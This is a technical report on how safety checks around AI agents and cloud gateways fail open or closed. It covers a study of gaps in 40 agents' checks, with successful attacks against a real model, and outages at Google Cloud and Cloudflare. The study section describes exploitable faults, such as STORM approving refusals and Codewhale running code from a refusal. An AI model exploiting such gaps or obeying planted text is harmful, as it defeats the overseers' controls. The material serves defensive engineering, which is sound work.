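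Google does not appear to have fixed the enforcer. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's own notes, lists no such fix up to version 0.64.0 of 14 October. Version 0.59.0 made a different check fail closed, which decides whether to trust a project folder. The notes are weak evidence, because the study also came out in October and most entries are a single line. The researchers privately sent maintainers the 38 faults they triggered in tests, along with patches. The enforcer was probably not among them, because the researchers screened out any fault that needs a non-default setting.

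Gemini CLI's remaining users are mostly businesses. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would move individual users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, on 18 June and keep supporting Gemini CLI for organizations with a license and for users with paid API keys.

Those organizations can also write fixed rules, which need no model. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, an administrator's rules always override a user's. But these rules can fail silently too. The engine reads an MCP server's name only up to the first underscore, so it treats `my_server` as `my`, and a rule that blocks the server's tools may never match. The configuration guide warns about this and recommends hyphens.

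In *Fail-Closed*, Bob (2026) reports a bug that makes the permission system of gptme, an agent outside the 40, fail open, and expects that most agent frameworks with an approval step have a fail-open bug too.

### Verdicts that programs misread or ignore

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." or to answer "No." with a numbered reason. The code approves the topic unless the reply begins with "No".

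| Model's reply | STORM's decision | Decision if only "Yes." counts as approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | Approve | Approve |
| No. The input violates reason 2. | Reject | Reject |
| no | Approve | Reject |
| I can't help with this topic. | Approve | Reject |

Unlike Gemini CLI's enforcer, STORM's code rejects the topic when it catches an error. But it treats any unexpected reply as approval. This will probably do little harm in STORM, where the worst result is an article on an unsuitable subject, but the same test would be a serious flaw in front of a payment tool.

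Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a fault at the enforcement point. In the researchers' test, its policy engine correctly decided to deny a click, but the code that carries out clicks never reads the decision. The attack succeeded in four of five runs. Amazon's gateway similarly doesn't enforce its decisions in log-only mode, but an administrator has chosen that mode.

The coding agent Codewhale runs part of a model's reply as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. It checks that there is code to run, but not that anyone has approved running it. In one test, the model refused to run the attacker's code and mentioned the marker while explaining why. Codewhale then ran two fragments of the explanation as Python.

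Other programs don't check whether the model chose a tool they offered it. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepts the names of tools that were not on the list. JARVIS, which assigns parts of a task to other AI models, picked one from outside its list in all five test runs, with no attacker involved. The model making the choice made up an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalog. Uppala's proxy checks each call a second time for this reason.

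Some checks work but cover only one path through the program. The study counts 101 gaps of this kind, in 28 of the 40 agents. SWE-agent, a coding agent, should carry out only one action per reply, but it enforces this limit for only one of the reply formats. GPT Researcher's developers had already added a cleaning step to stop scripts hidden in a report from running in the reader's browser. They added it to two of the components that display text but missed a third, in the chat panel, where the study's test script ran in all five attempts. These are failures of complete mediation, and anyone who inspects only the main path will conclude that the check works.

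### Why counting checks is misleading

Of the 496 call sites, 82% have checks in code both before and after the call to the model. Of the 492 with a list of expected conditions, only 26 (5.3%) meet every condition on their list, and the typical call site meets a third. Among call sites that steer the program, 91% have checks on both sides, but only 5.8% meet every condition.

The 5.3% makes the programs look worse than they are, because a call site fails if it misses a single condition. Call sites have between five and six expected conditions on average. A program that met each of five conditions 90% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 59% of the time. A fairer figure is the share of individual conditions that the programs do not fully meet, which is 63%. Of all conditions, they cover 39% only partly, omit 15%, contradict 5%, and enforce 4% too late or too weakly.

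Programs seem to do so badly because much of their checking is meant to keep them running. After a model replies, the most common measures extract the usable part of the reply (557 cases) or handle errors and try again (479). Only 114 compare a value with an approved list or range. Substituting a default after an error is sensible when the model is writing a summary, but in a safety check it can allow an action because the check failed.

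The researchers call this fail-open handling and count 146 gaps of this kind in 30 agents. It accounts for 57 of the 130 cases (44%) in which the code contradicts what they expected. However, not all 146 gaps are gates that open when they break, because the researchers include any default that replaces an invalid reply. One of their examples, JARVIS, calls no tool unless the reply contains "yes", so the worst its default can do is leave a task undone.

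All these figures depend on lists that a model wrote. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different conditions. A list can also be too demanding, since a condition qualifies if it prevents any failure, even one as minor as an empty paragraph in a report. So a call site can miss a condition on its list without putting anyone at risk.

The human review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study's own authors did the review, and they judged existing lists instead of writing their own, which probably made them more likely to accept what they read. They agreed with each other very often, partly because they approved nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for the expected conditions and 0.33 for whether a description was free of details from the code. The researchers prefer another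 measure, which gives 0.95 and 0.92, because kappa can be very low when almost all labels are the same.

The derivation agent could also have learned details of the code from the descriptions, because the agent that wrote them had read the code. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this. Excluding the affected call sites changes the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point, so these leaks probably had little effect. The 63% is good evidence that checks are often incomplete, but it is not a precise error rate.

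### How many of the gaps are dangerous

The 63% corresponds to 1,697 gaps, which the researchers screened by hand for those that could cause a security problem. They excluded 1,407, or 83%. The largest group, 716 gaps, affects what happens before the model replies and doesn't change what the program does with the reply. Another 303 are harmless because a different check limits or stops the bad value. In 137 cases the value never reaches anything relevant to security, and in 132 the worst result is a crash or poorer work. Another 84 are in unused code or need a non-default setting.

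This last exclusion is debatable, because the people who turn on an optional safety check are those who most want it to work. The rule would exclude the fault in Gemini CLI's enforcer, which is off by default.

The other 290 gaps are exploitable in the study's sense, meaning a bad reply at that call site could lead to a harmful effect. Because a gap at a vulnerable call site can be unrelated to the attack, the researchers assessed whether adding each missing check would block or at least narrow the attack.

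| Kind of gap | Gaps | Exploitable | Adding the check would block or narrow the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Check covers only some paths | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| Action not compared with what the program offered | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Content of the reply not checked | 253 | 81 | 20 |
| All kinds, including those not listed | 1,697 | 290 | 114 |

By this measure, failing open is among the least important faults in the study. An attacker who can get a model to return a well-formed but harmful reply doesn't need anything to break. Most developers would benefit more from checking that a proposed action is one the program offered, and from applying existing checks on every path.

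However, the screening may underrate failing open, because it covered only bad values from an attacker's text or a model's mistake. That leaves out cases where a check is unreachable for an hour while the agent keeps working.

How much such an outage matters depends on its cause. Suppose 100 harmful calls reach a check that misses 17% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in one test, and that returns no verdict 1% of the time. If the failures are random, about 18 harmful calls get through when the check fails open and about 17 when it fails closed. Reducing the misses would then help far more than making the check fail closed. But if someone can make the check fail at will, failing open could let all 100 through.

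### Attacks and patches

The 114 gaps in the last column of the table come from 60 faults, because one fault can cause several gaps. The researchers rated 9 of the faults critical and 21 high-severity. They then tried to make each fault cause harm in a running program, and succeeded with 38. Two of these needed no model, and the other 36 worked against a real model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts to phrase each attack, so the tests show that a fault can cause harm but don't measure how often it would.

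The other 22 faults aren't necessarily safe. In 15 cases, the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safety filter blocked it. Khoj, a personal assistant, skips an authorization check before it runs a tool, but the attack failed in all ten runs because the model refused, ignored the planted text or used the wrong format. A company that switched to a cheaper or more compliant model could lose this protection without changing its own code.

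The researchers wrote a patch for each of the 38 faults, from 1 to 366 lines long, to enforce the missing condition. The patches stopped the original attack in every case and a variation of it in 35. They closed 23 faults completely and left 15 partly open. Fixing some of those 15 requires judging meaning, which can't be done with a fixed pattern, and fixing others requires isolation that a patch can't add.

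It is less certain that the patches don't block legitimate work. The researchers could run existing tests offline for only 19 of the 38 programs, and all of those tests passed. Such tests can reveal a broken feature, but they rarely measure how often a new check blocks a harmless request.

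## What gateway software does when its policy service does not answer

Gemini CLI's enforcer fails open because of how its code handles errors, and users can't change that without editing the program. Most gateway software lets the operator choose. In these products, a proxy is the enforcement point and checks each request with a separate policy service. A setting determines what the proxy does if the service returns an error or takes too long.

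Envoy, an open-source proxy that many companies run in front of their services, refuses requests when its policy service does not answer, unless the operator sets `failure_mode_allow` to true, according to the copy of its API documentation on pkg.go.dev. agentgateway, the open-source proxy for agents in Olivier's set-up, also refuses them by default. Kubernetes by default rejects a proposed change to a cluster if the admission webhook, a program that checks such changes, does not answer, according to the conference talk *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that refuses requests when Amazon Bedrock Guardrails fails. Guardrails is AWS's filter for harmful content and can run as a separate service behind a gateway.

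Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, is the exception. Microsoft has documented that a request completes without filtering when the content filter is unavailable.

| Software | Default when the check fails | Default timeout | What the caller then receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy's external authorization filter | Refuse | 0.2 seconds | Code 403, the same as for a denial |
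| agentgateway's external authorization | Refuse | 2 seconds | Code 403 |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Refuse | 10 seconds | An error, and the change doesn't happen |
| MuleSoft's gateway with Bedrock Guardrails | Refuse | 5 seconds | Code 503, where a denial gives 403 |
| Azure OpenAI's content filter | Complete the request unfiltered, in Microsoft's past wording | — | The model's reply, with an error in the filter results |

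### When a slow check looks like a denial

The timeout can matter as much as the failure setting. CNOE's *Feature Specification* (2026) describes a fault in an open-source platform that gives engineers a chat agent with tools. On a fresh installation, the agent reported that every MCP server was unavailable, although the servers were healthy and the user was allowed to use them.

The platform used agentgateway, which at the time allowed the policy service 200 milliseconds per check. When the agent asked all the servers for their tool lists at once, the gateway sent one check per server. The policy service had just started, and each check took 75 to 150 milliseconds or more, so the checks queued up. If the service had handled them one at a time at 100 milliseconds each, it would have answered only two in time. The gateway refused the requests whose checks were late, and the agent tried each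 server only once and treated every refusal as permanent.

CNOE raised the limit to 10 seconds and kept the gateway fail-closed. agentgateway's *External authorization* now lists a default of 2 seconds. Envoy's *External Authorization* still lists 200 milliseconds, with a note that a server may need longer while it warms up.

During a real outage, a long timeout makes each request wait for the full limit before the gateway refuses it. At 100 calls a minute and a 10-second limit, about 17 calls would be waiting at any moment.

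The specification also requires the agent to retry temporary failures a limited number of times and to tell users when a server is still starting up. Retrying correctly is difficult because the agent may receive code 403 both for a late check and for a real denial. If it retried every 403, it would also retry requests that the policy forbids. CNOE therefore advises against retrying a 403 unless something else, such as a timeout signal, shows that the check failed.

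MuleSoft avoids the problem by using separate codes. Envoy's operators can do the same by changing `status_on_error`. This field sets the code for errors and defaults to 403, according to Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*.

If CNOE's gateway had failed open, it would have let the late requests in the same burst through unchecked. All the tools would have worked, and the installation would have looked healthy. Envoy counts the requests it lets through when the check itself fails, so an operator who watches the counter can notice the problem. But the counter gives only a total and doesn't show which requests went unchecked.

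agentgateway can also store verdicts and reuse them, for example for five minutes. During a short outage, requests that the service has recently approved would then keep working, much as a gate that fails stale keeps working from an old configuration. The drawback, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, is that permissions may change in the meantime. Olivier presents the gateway as a kill switch, because withdrawing a task's authority stops the agent's next call, but with a five-minute store the agent could repeat approved calls for up to five minutes. The operator must also list every property of a request that affects the verdict. If the list leaves out the user's identity, one user's approval can admit another user.

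### Settings that share a name

In agentgateway, "FailOpen" and "FailClosed" also control what happens when the proxy combines several MCP servers and one of them is down. "FailClosed" ends the agent's whole session. "FailOpen" leaves out the broken server and continues with the others, so the agent loses some tools but no call skips a check. If a company banned "FailOpen" everywhere, its agents would lose every tool whenever one of these servers crashed.

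An external processor is a service that can inspect or rewrite a request. For such a service, "FailOpen" applies only until the proxy starts sending it the request body. If the processor fails after that, the proxy refuses the request, so an operator who chose "FailOpen" to preserve availability would still get some refusals.

### Content filters

When a content filter runs as a separate service, the gateway's settings determine what happens to a request if the filter fails. By default, agentgateway and MuleSoft both refuse the request if Bedrock Guardrails doesn't respond. MuleSoft can instead be set to let the text through unmoderated. AWS rejects Bedrock requests that exceed an account's quota, so even when the filter is working, a gateway could get no verdict during heavy traffic if its calls to the filter reach such a limit.

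Google's Agent Gateway can send requests to Google's filter, Model Armor. Every sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* fails closed if the policy service does not answer within one second. The Chinese version, *使用 Service Extensions 委派授權*, has `failOpen: true` in one of the corresponding samples, perhaps because the translation is out of date. Operators often copy such samples, so two who followed the same instructions in different languages could end up with opposite settings.

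Azure OpenAI's filter is part of Microsoft's own service. Microsoft says that if the filter fails, the reply still arrives, with an error in the filter results, so the customer's program has to notice that filtering didn't happen. In Microsoft's example of a normal reply, the filter results list categories such as violence and self-harm, each with a severity and whether the filter removed anything. If the filter finds harmful content, according to Microsoft's guidance, the program receives either an error on the call or a reply with `content_filter` as its finish reason.

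A developer can make the application fail closed by checking the filter results for this error:

```
reply = ask_model(prompt)
if reply.filter_results contain an error:
    withhold the reply and run none of its tool calls
```

Also withholding any reply that lacks filter results could block replies that the filter had passed, because Microsoft describes successful replies that contain no moderation details. Developers need to find out whether their version of the service includes those details in successful replies.

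The error helps only programs that check for it. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Azure users who had run into the error discussed it as a bug that interfered with their tool calls. One noticed that the message seemed to mean no filtering had taken place. Microsoft runs the filter and can change how it fails, so customers should confirm the current behavior, and whether any setting alters it, before they rely on it.

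### How a Kubernetes cluster can lock itself out

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines an admission webhook as an HTTP callback that receives admission requests and acts on them. Suppose a company wants its cluster to run only approved versions of its agents. It writes a webhook that checks every new pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs software. The central API server, which handles all changes to the cluster, calls the webhook before it creates a pod. The webhook runs in a pod on the same cluster, and its `failurePolicy` is the default, `Fail`.

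1. The machine that runs the webhook's only pod crashes.
2. Kubernetes notices that the pod is missing and asks the API server to create a replacement.
3. The rule covers every new pod, so the API server asks the webhook whether it may create the replacement.
4. Nothing answers. When the timeout expires, the API server applies Fail and refuses to create the pod.
5. Kubernetes tries again and gets the same refusal, because the webhook can't start until the webhook has approved it.

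Pods that are already running keep running, so users may notice nothing at first. But the cluster can no longer replace pods that crash or add pods when traffic rises. A person has to break the loop by deleting the webhook's registration or changing its policy to Ignore. Kubernetes doesn't send changes to these registrations through webhooks, so this break-glass access still works while the webhook is down. It requires someone on duty who recognizes the problem and has permission to make the change.

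The most direct remedy is to exempt the webhook's own pods. An example in *Admission Controllers*, a set of unofficial notes, excludes the webhook's namespace (a named section of the cluster) and `kube-system`, which holds Kubernetes' own components. The API server then creates the replacement pod without calling the webhook. However, anyone who can create pods in an exempt namespace can bypass the gate and run unapproved software there, so the company must restrict who has that permission.

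Such exemptions are easy to get wrong. *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations*, from SysEleven, a company that runs Kubernetes clusters for customers, warns that the rule checks a namespace's labels, not its name. A rule that looks for a label called `name` looks right but doesn't work. The paper also warns that an exemption written as a note attached to the pod fails when the webhook is down, because the API server ignores the note and calls the webhook, which has to read it and let the pod through.

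Narrowing a webhook's scope limits the damage when it fails. A webhook that checks only network rules, for example, can't stop its own pod from starting. Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, used to receive requests about every kind of resource. Since version 1.5.0 it has registered only for the kinds its policies mention, according to Kyverno's *Dynamic Webhook Configurations*.

Running several copies on different machines makes the deadlock less likely, but doesn't help if one faulty update takes them all down.

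Some webhooks can use Ignore. KEDA, which adds and removes pods as demand changes, registers its webhooks this way, so an outage doesn't block changes, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* (version 2.13). This is reasonable for a check that catches configuration mistakes. It is riskier for a security check, because a pod that enters during the outage stays in the cluster afterwards. The webhook only checks requests as they arrive, so somebody has to look for the pods it missed.

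The Ignore setting also needs a short timeout. SysEleven's older guidance describes a case where the webhook and the program requesting the change both had a 30-second limit. The program could give up just as the API server was about to ignore the failure and go ahead. The user would then see a failed request even though the gate was set to fail open. The limit for a webhook is now 10 seconds by default and can be as short as one second.

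### Choosing between open and closed

During an outage, failing open costs something for each harmful request that the gate would have stopped, and failing closed costs something for each harmless request that it refuses. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, L the loss from one of them, and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. When p is small, failing open is cheaper if

p × L < c

The table applies this to two gates during a 30-minute outage. The amounts are invented, and a working gate is assumed to catch every harmful request.

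| | Reading documents | Sending payments |
|---|---|---|
| Requests during the outage | 3,000 | 300 |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss from one harmful request | €500 | €5,000 |
| Cost of refusing one harmless request | €0.20 | €3 |
| **Expected cost of failing open** | **€150** | **€1,500** |
| **Expected cost of failing closed** | **€600** | **€900** |

On these figures, the document gate should fail open and the payment gate should fail closed. But if the documents were medical records and one improper reading cost €5,000, failing open would cost €1,500, and the document gate should fail closed too.

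The length of the outage doesn't appear in the formula, because an outage twice as long would affect twice as many requests and double both costs. In practice length matters because c changes with time. After a two-second outage, a retry succeeds and a refusal costs almost nothing, so even the document gate can fail closed with little loss. After a day, refused payments start to miss their due dates, which is a reason to have staff who can approve urgent payments by hand. This costs far less than letting every payment through.

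The formula doesn't hold for an attacker who causes the outage and sends harmful requests while it lasts. If the attacker made 100 improper readings, the loss would be €50,000. Failing open saves €450 in an accidental outage, so it would take about 111 such outages to make up for one attack.

Attackers can sometimes get past a fail-open gate without bringing down the policy service. An Envoy advisory on GitHub describes a flaw that let outside clients make the authorization check fail on their own requests. If the operator had chosen to fail open, those requests skipped authorization. The service could have kept working normally for everyone else, so an operator who watched only for outages would not have noticed. If the timeout is short, an attacker might also get through by slowing the service down.

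The argument for failing open is still serious. The agentgateway documentation on external processors presents failing open as a way to keep the services behind the proxy available when the processor isn't. A check that adds little protection shouldn't be able to stop a business, and after its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, Google decided to make some of its own checks fail open. Users also tend to switch off a gate that keeps getting in their way, as many did with Claude Code's prompts.

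Both arguments can be right about different calls. An operator can decide which applies to a tool by asking what someone could do with half an hour of unlimited, unchecked access to it. This is safer than judging by the average request, because an attacker chooses which requests to send. Someone could do very little harm by looking up opening hours or reading published manuals, so the gate for those calls can fail open. The gate for confidential files should fail closed, even if most requests for them are harmless. The operator can use retries and a second copy of the policy service to reduce how many legitimate requests that gate blocks.

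The software allows this division. In Olivier's set-up, each route to a model or tool server has its own authorization settings, including one for what happens when the policy service does not answer. Every route is set to deny, but an operator could change that setting for the route to the manuals and leave the payment route as it is.

If an agent can both read and send, the sending gate should have the stricter setting. Suppose planted text leads the agent to open a confidential file while the reading gate is failing open. If the sending gate fails closed, the agent still can't email the file to an outsider. This works even when both gates lose the same policy service at once, but it doesn't protect the file from the person using the agent, who can read it in the agent's reply.

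## Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Customers' programs use Google Cloud through APIs, interfaces that accept requests, such as to store a file or send a prompt to a Gemini model. Before Google carries out a request, a program called Service Control checks whether the request complies with policy and whether the caller is authorized and within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. On 12 June 2025 Service Control crashed worldwide, and Google's APIs began rejecting requests.

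Google runs a copy of Service Control in every region, and each copy reads policies from its own region's database. If one region loses power, the others keep working. But every API request has to pass through one of these copies. They all run the same code, and they all read the same policies because Google sends each policy change to every regional database within seconds. Service Control is therefore a single entry point despite its many copies, and it is exposed to what NIST calls common mode failure.

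### How one record stopped every region

Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes the failure in this order:

1. On 29 May Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.
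2. The code had no error handling for missing data. It also had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn the feature on gradually, starting with its own projects. Google believes that a flag would have exposed the fault before customers noticed it.
3. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update wrote a quota policy with blank fields into the databases.
4. The databases copied the policy worldwide within seconds.
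5. Each copy of Service Control read the policy, tried to use data that wasn't there, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The new code had an off switch, which they were ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had rolled out everywhere after 40.

Releasing the code gradually gave no protection because the policy data wasn't released gradually. Since the engineers noticed the crashes quickly, sending the policy to one region first and waiting ten minutes would probably have confined the outage to that region. Google has since promised to spread such data in steps, with time to detect problems. This remedy is also relevant to Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025.

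The drawback is that policy changes take effect later. A customer can usually wait an hour for a higher quota, but if Google needs to cancel a stolen key, an hour's delay gives the thief another hour to use it. Urgent changes need a faster route, which could again send a bad record to every region at once.

### The overload in us-central1

In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, the recovery caused a second problem when many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read from.

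The usual protection is randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and doubles the maximum wait after each failure. If 1,200 restarting copies each read the table at a random moment in the next minute, it receives about 20 requests a second, instead of 1,200 in a single second if they all read it at once. Service Control didn't have this protection, so engineers had to limit how fast copies restarted and send some traffic to other databases.

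Published figures for the length of the outage range from two hours to more than seven because they measure different things. The times below come from Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status posts.

| Event | Pacific time | Time since the start at 10:49 |
|---|---|---|
| All regions except us-central1 had recovered | 12:48 | 1 hour 59 minutes |
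| us-central1 had recovered, and Google's official outage ended | 13:49 | 3 hours |
| The last product, Vertex AI Online Prediction, had recovered | 18:18 | 7 hours 29 minutes |

Customers' experience was closest to the middle figure. GitLab, which hosts software projects, measured 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025). Ventrata warned that some of its customers' checkout orders and payments might not go through. Virtual machines and data streams already running on Google Cloud were unaffected, much as existing pods keep running when a Kubernetes webhook goes down.

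Google's public status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared 57 minutes after the outage began, at 11:46. By then Google had known the cause for more than 45 minutes. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with their services. An alarm on another provider would have avoided this.

Some callers also got a misleading error code. Google reported mostly 503 errors, which mean that a service is unavailable. But *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that Spotify returned 401 errors throughout the outage. A 401 normally means that the caller lacks valid credentials. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a denial, but this is uncertain because Google's report describes only crashes. A program that treats a 401 as final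 would have stopped trying, as CNOE's agent did when its gateway was slow.

### The AI services that failed

Google's list of affected products includes its speech, translation and customer-service AI, as well as the Vertex Gemini API, which gives companies' programs access to Gemini models. These products are Google Cloud APIs, so they depended directly on Service Control.

Cloudflare's AI services depended indirectly on Google Cloud. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that every request to Workers AI, which runs models on Cloudflare's network, failed during the incident. Errors at Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a proxy between applications and model providers, peaked at 97% of requests. Both services read their configuration from Workers KV, a Cloudflare storage service that kept its central data partly with an outside cloud provider. Hartman and Desai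 don't name the provider, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a Cloudflare spokesperson identified it as Google Cloud.

Cloudflare had accepted this risk. Its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had moved to a single outside storage provider earlier that year to simplify the system, as a temporary step while it built its own storage.

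OpenAI's single sign-on and other login methods failed for about two hours, according to IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's status posts. OpenAI attributed this to problems at several outside internet providers, which it didn't name. Cloudflare may have been one of them. ThousandEyes describes the failure spreading through Cloudflare to services with no direct relationship with Google, but OpenAI's posts don't confirm that this caused its login problems.

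IsDown's *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai* (2025) records greatly elevated 503 errors across Anthropic's services for about three hours. SiliconANGLE lists Anthropic, Replit and Character among the affected companies that rely on Google's services, and VentureBeat adds the coding tool Windsurf and the developer services LlamaCloud and Weights & Biases. Neither article specifies which services each one depended on. A company that used Gemini as its main model and Claude as its backup could have had trouble with both at once.

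### How Cloudflare's own gates failed

Several of Cloudflare's security products are gates that need data from Workers KV, so the outage also triggered their failure settings. Access, which checks people's identities before letting them into company applications, failed closed and rejected every log-in that relied on identity. Gateway, which applies a company's rules to its internet traffic, also failed closed, because failing open would have let traffic bypass those rules.

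Cloudflare chose differently for Turnstile, which websites use to tell people from bots. It switched off the failing checks so that visitors could continue. Turnstile could still detect bots, but while the checks were off, a valid token could work more than once, and an attacker might have used this to get past Turnstile.

WARP, the program that connects employees' devices to Cloudflare, has an emergency override that disconnects them. The override is a form of break-glass access, but it also depended on Workers KV and stopped working when users were most likely to need it.

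The refusals also created extra load, because devices that had lost their connection tried to register again. These requests strained several Cloudflare locations, including São Paulo and Philadelphia. Some ordinary web traffic there became slow or failed, although Cloudflare's web delivery service didn't depend directly on the broken storage. Retries can therefore spread a fail-closed gate's outage to services that don't use the gate.

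### Which checks can fail open

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. The incident report doesn't specify which checks this covers.

Separating the checks would help even without a change to the authorization check. On 12 June the faulty quota code crashed the program that also handled authorization, so Google lost both. A safer design could look like this, in simplified form:

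```
check(request):
    if authorize(request) does not return ALLOW:   # includes errors
        return REFUSE
    try:
        result = check_quota(request)
    on any error or timeout:
        record the error
        return ALLOW                               # only quota fails open
    if result is OVER_LIMIT:
        return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

The quota check would have to run as a separate process, because the kind of crash Google described usually ends the whole program before it can handle the error.

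Failing open is reasonable for most quota checks. Suppose a customer may send 600 requests a minute, and a bug makes its program send 6,000. If the quota check is down for 40 minutes, Google handles 216,000 requests over the limit. At one cent each, they cost €2,160, which Google can bill to the customer afterwards if it still records usage. Failing closed would prevent that loss by refusing all customers' requests, even though the great majority of customers are within their limits.

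But quotas also protect shared machines from overload, and they matter most after an outage, when many programs retry at once. A generous fixed limit in the gate's own code could stop the most excessive use without needing a policy record. Some limits, such as a cap on password guesses, also serve security, and an attacker would benefit if they failed open. For these, the gate could keep using the last valid limit.

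A missed authorization check can do irreversible harm. According to Google Cloud's *Checking Status*, Service Control's status check verifies that a customer's project is live, that the customer has enabled the service, and that the API key is valid and used within its restrictions. If this check failed open, someone with a canceled key might be able to read the customer's files, and Google could refund the charges but not undo the disclosure.

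Google's current instructions for services that call Service Control treat the two checks differently. Google Cloud's *Package google.api.servicecontrol.v1* requires callers to let a request through if the quota check returns a server error. Service Control may return such errors deliberately, so that no caller comes to depend on the quota check. Returning errors deliberately is a good way to test a failure setting, because the error-handling code runs regularly instead of for the first time in an emergency.

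For the status check, the instructions recommend storing each verdict for 60 seconds and relying on stored verdicts for much longer if Service Control returns errors. As with agentgateway's stored verdicts, regular customers can then keep working through an outage, but a recently canceled key may still be accepted. The gate should refuse callers with no stored verdict during an outage. Cloudflare's outage had a similar effect on its authenticated, encrypted service for looking up internet addresses. People with valid sessions were unaffected, but others couldn't start or renew one.

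If these instructions already applied in June 2025, they didn't keep Google's own APIs running, and the incident report doesn't explain why. Google's API servers may follow different rules from the services the instructions cover.

### Progress on the repairs

After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy updates until it could fully repair the system. Besides separating the checks and spreading data gradually, it promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default, to check that its systems use randomized backoff, and to keep its monitoring and status page running when Google Cloud is down.

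The incident report gives no completion dates for this work. Google Cloud's November 2026 report on a power failure at a British data center marks many individual repairs as completed or gives an expected completion date. In a commentary on the 2025 outage, BTW Media called on Google to publish the status of its most important repairs and how it had tested them. It also wanted Google to disclose which checks fail open, which fail closed and which use older data, information that customers need to plan for the next outage.

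## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

For about three hours on 18 November 2025, many people could not open ChatGPT or Claude in a web browser, although the models were running. OpenAI (2025) reported that its websites returned errors while its API, backend services and the ChatGPT and Sora phone apps worked throughout. Anthropic's status notices, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), list only the claude.ai website as affected. Both companies blamed an unnamed outside supplier, which SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) identifies as Cloudflare.

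About a fifth of the world's websites use Cloudflare. A visitor's request first reaches Cloudflare's core proxy, which applies the protections the website's owner has chosen and then passes the request on. These websites therefore depend on a single entry point that another company runs. One of the proxy's modules, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a person. Owners can write rules that block requests with low scores, which indicate bots. On 18 November this module failed, and visitors could not reach websites that were working normally.

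### How a list of features stopped the proxy

The bot model reads a feature file, a list of the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes, because bots change their behavior to avoid detection, and sends it to every machine on its network. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive traces the failure to a change in the database used to generate this file (Prince, 2025).

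1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions. Users could already read a second set of tables that lay beneath the ones they normally queried. The change also let them see the descriptions of those underlying tables.
2. The query that builds the feature file asks for the columns of a table by the table's name. It now found the name in two places and returned duplicate columns.
3. The resulting file had more than 200 features. The module reserves memory for at most 200, which had seemed generous because it used only about 60.
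4. The newer version of the proxy checked the limit and produced an error. The code that received the error had no instructions for handling it, so the program stopped and the visitor got an error page.

The query looked like this:

```
SELECT name, type
FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
ORDER BY name;
```

Adding `AND database = 'default'` to the condition would have excluded the duplicates. The filter was unnecessary when the query was written, because the database then showed users only one set of descriptions.

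A memory limit is a sensible precaution, and rejecting the file was correct. But the module was not programmed to keep using the working file it had from five minutes earlier.

### Two accidental failure settings

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of the proxy to a newer one, and the two versions failed differently.

| Proxy version | Customer's use of bot scores | What visitors got |
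|---|---|---|
| Newer | Traffic passes through the bot module | An error page |
| Older | A rule blocks low scores | A refusal, as if they were bots |
| Older | No rule uses the scores | The website as usual |

The older proxy kept running without a valid score and gave every request a zero. A zero looks like a confident verdict that the visitor is a bot, so customers' rules blocked real people. Gemini CLI's enforcer does the opposite and replaces an error with "allow". In both programs, the code that acts on the verdict receives no sign that the check failed. If the older proxy had used a separate value for "no score", customers could have written a rule for it.

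The older proxy's bot scores of zero may have affected some of OpenAI's visitors. OpenAI reports 403 and 504 errors, whereas the newer proxy returned mostly 500s. According to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), Cloudflare normally sends suspected bots a 403 with a test. But OpenAI doesn't explain the codes, and a 403 can have other causes.

Nobody had chosen either outcome. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published a month later, identifies two places where a deliberate setting would probably have spared customers the disruption. The module should have used tested defaults when it couldn't read the file. If the module still failed, the proxy should have let the traffic through with an acceptable substitute for the score.

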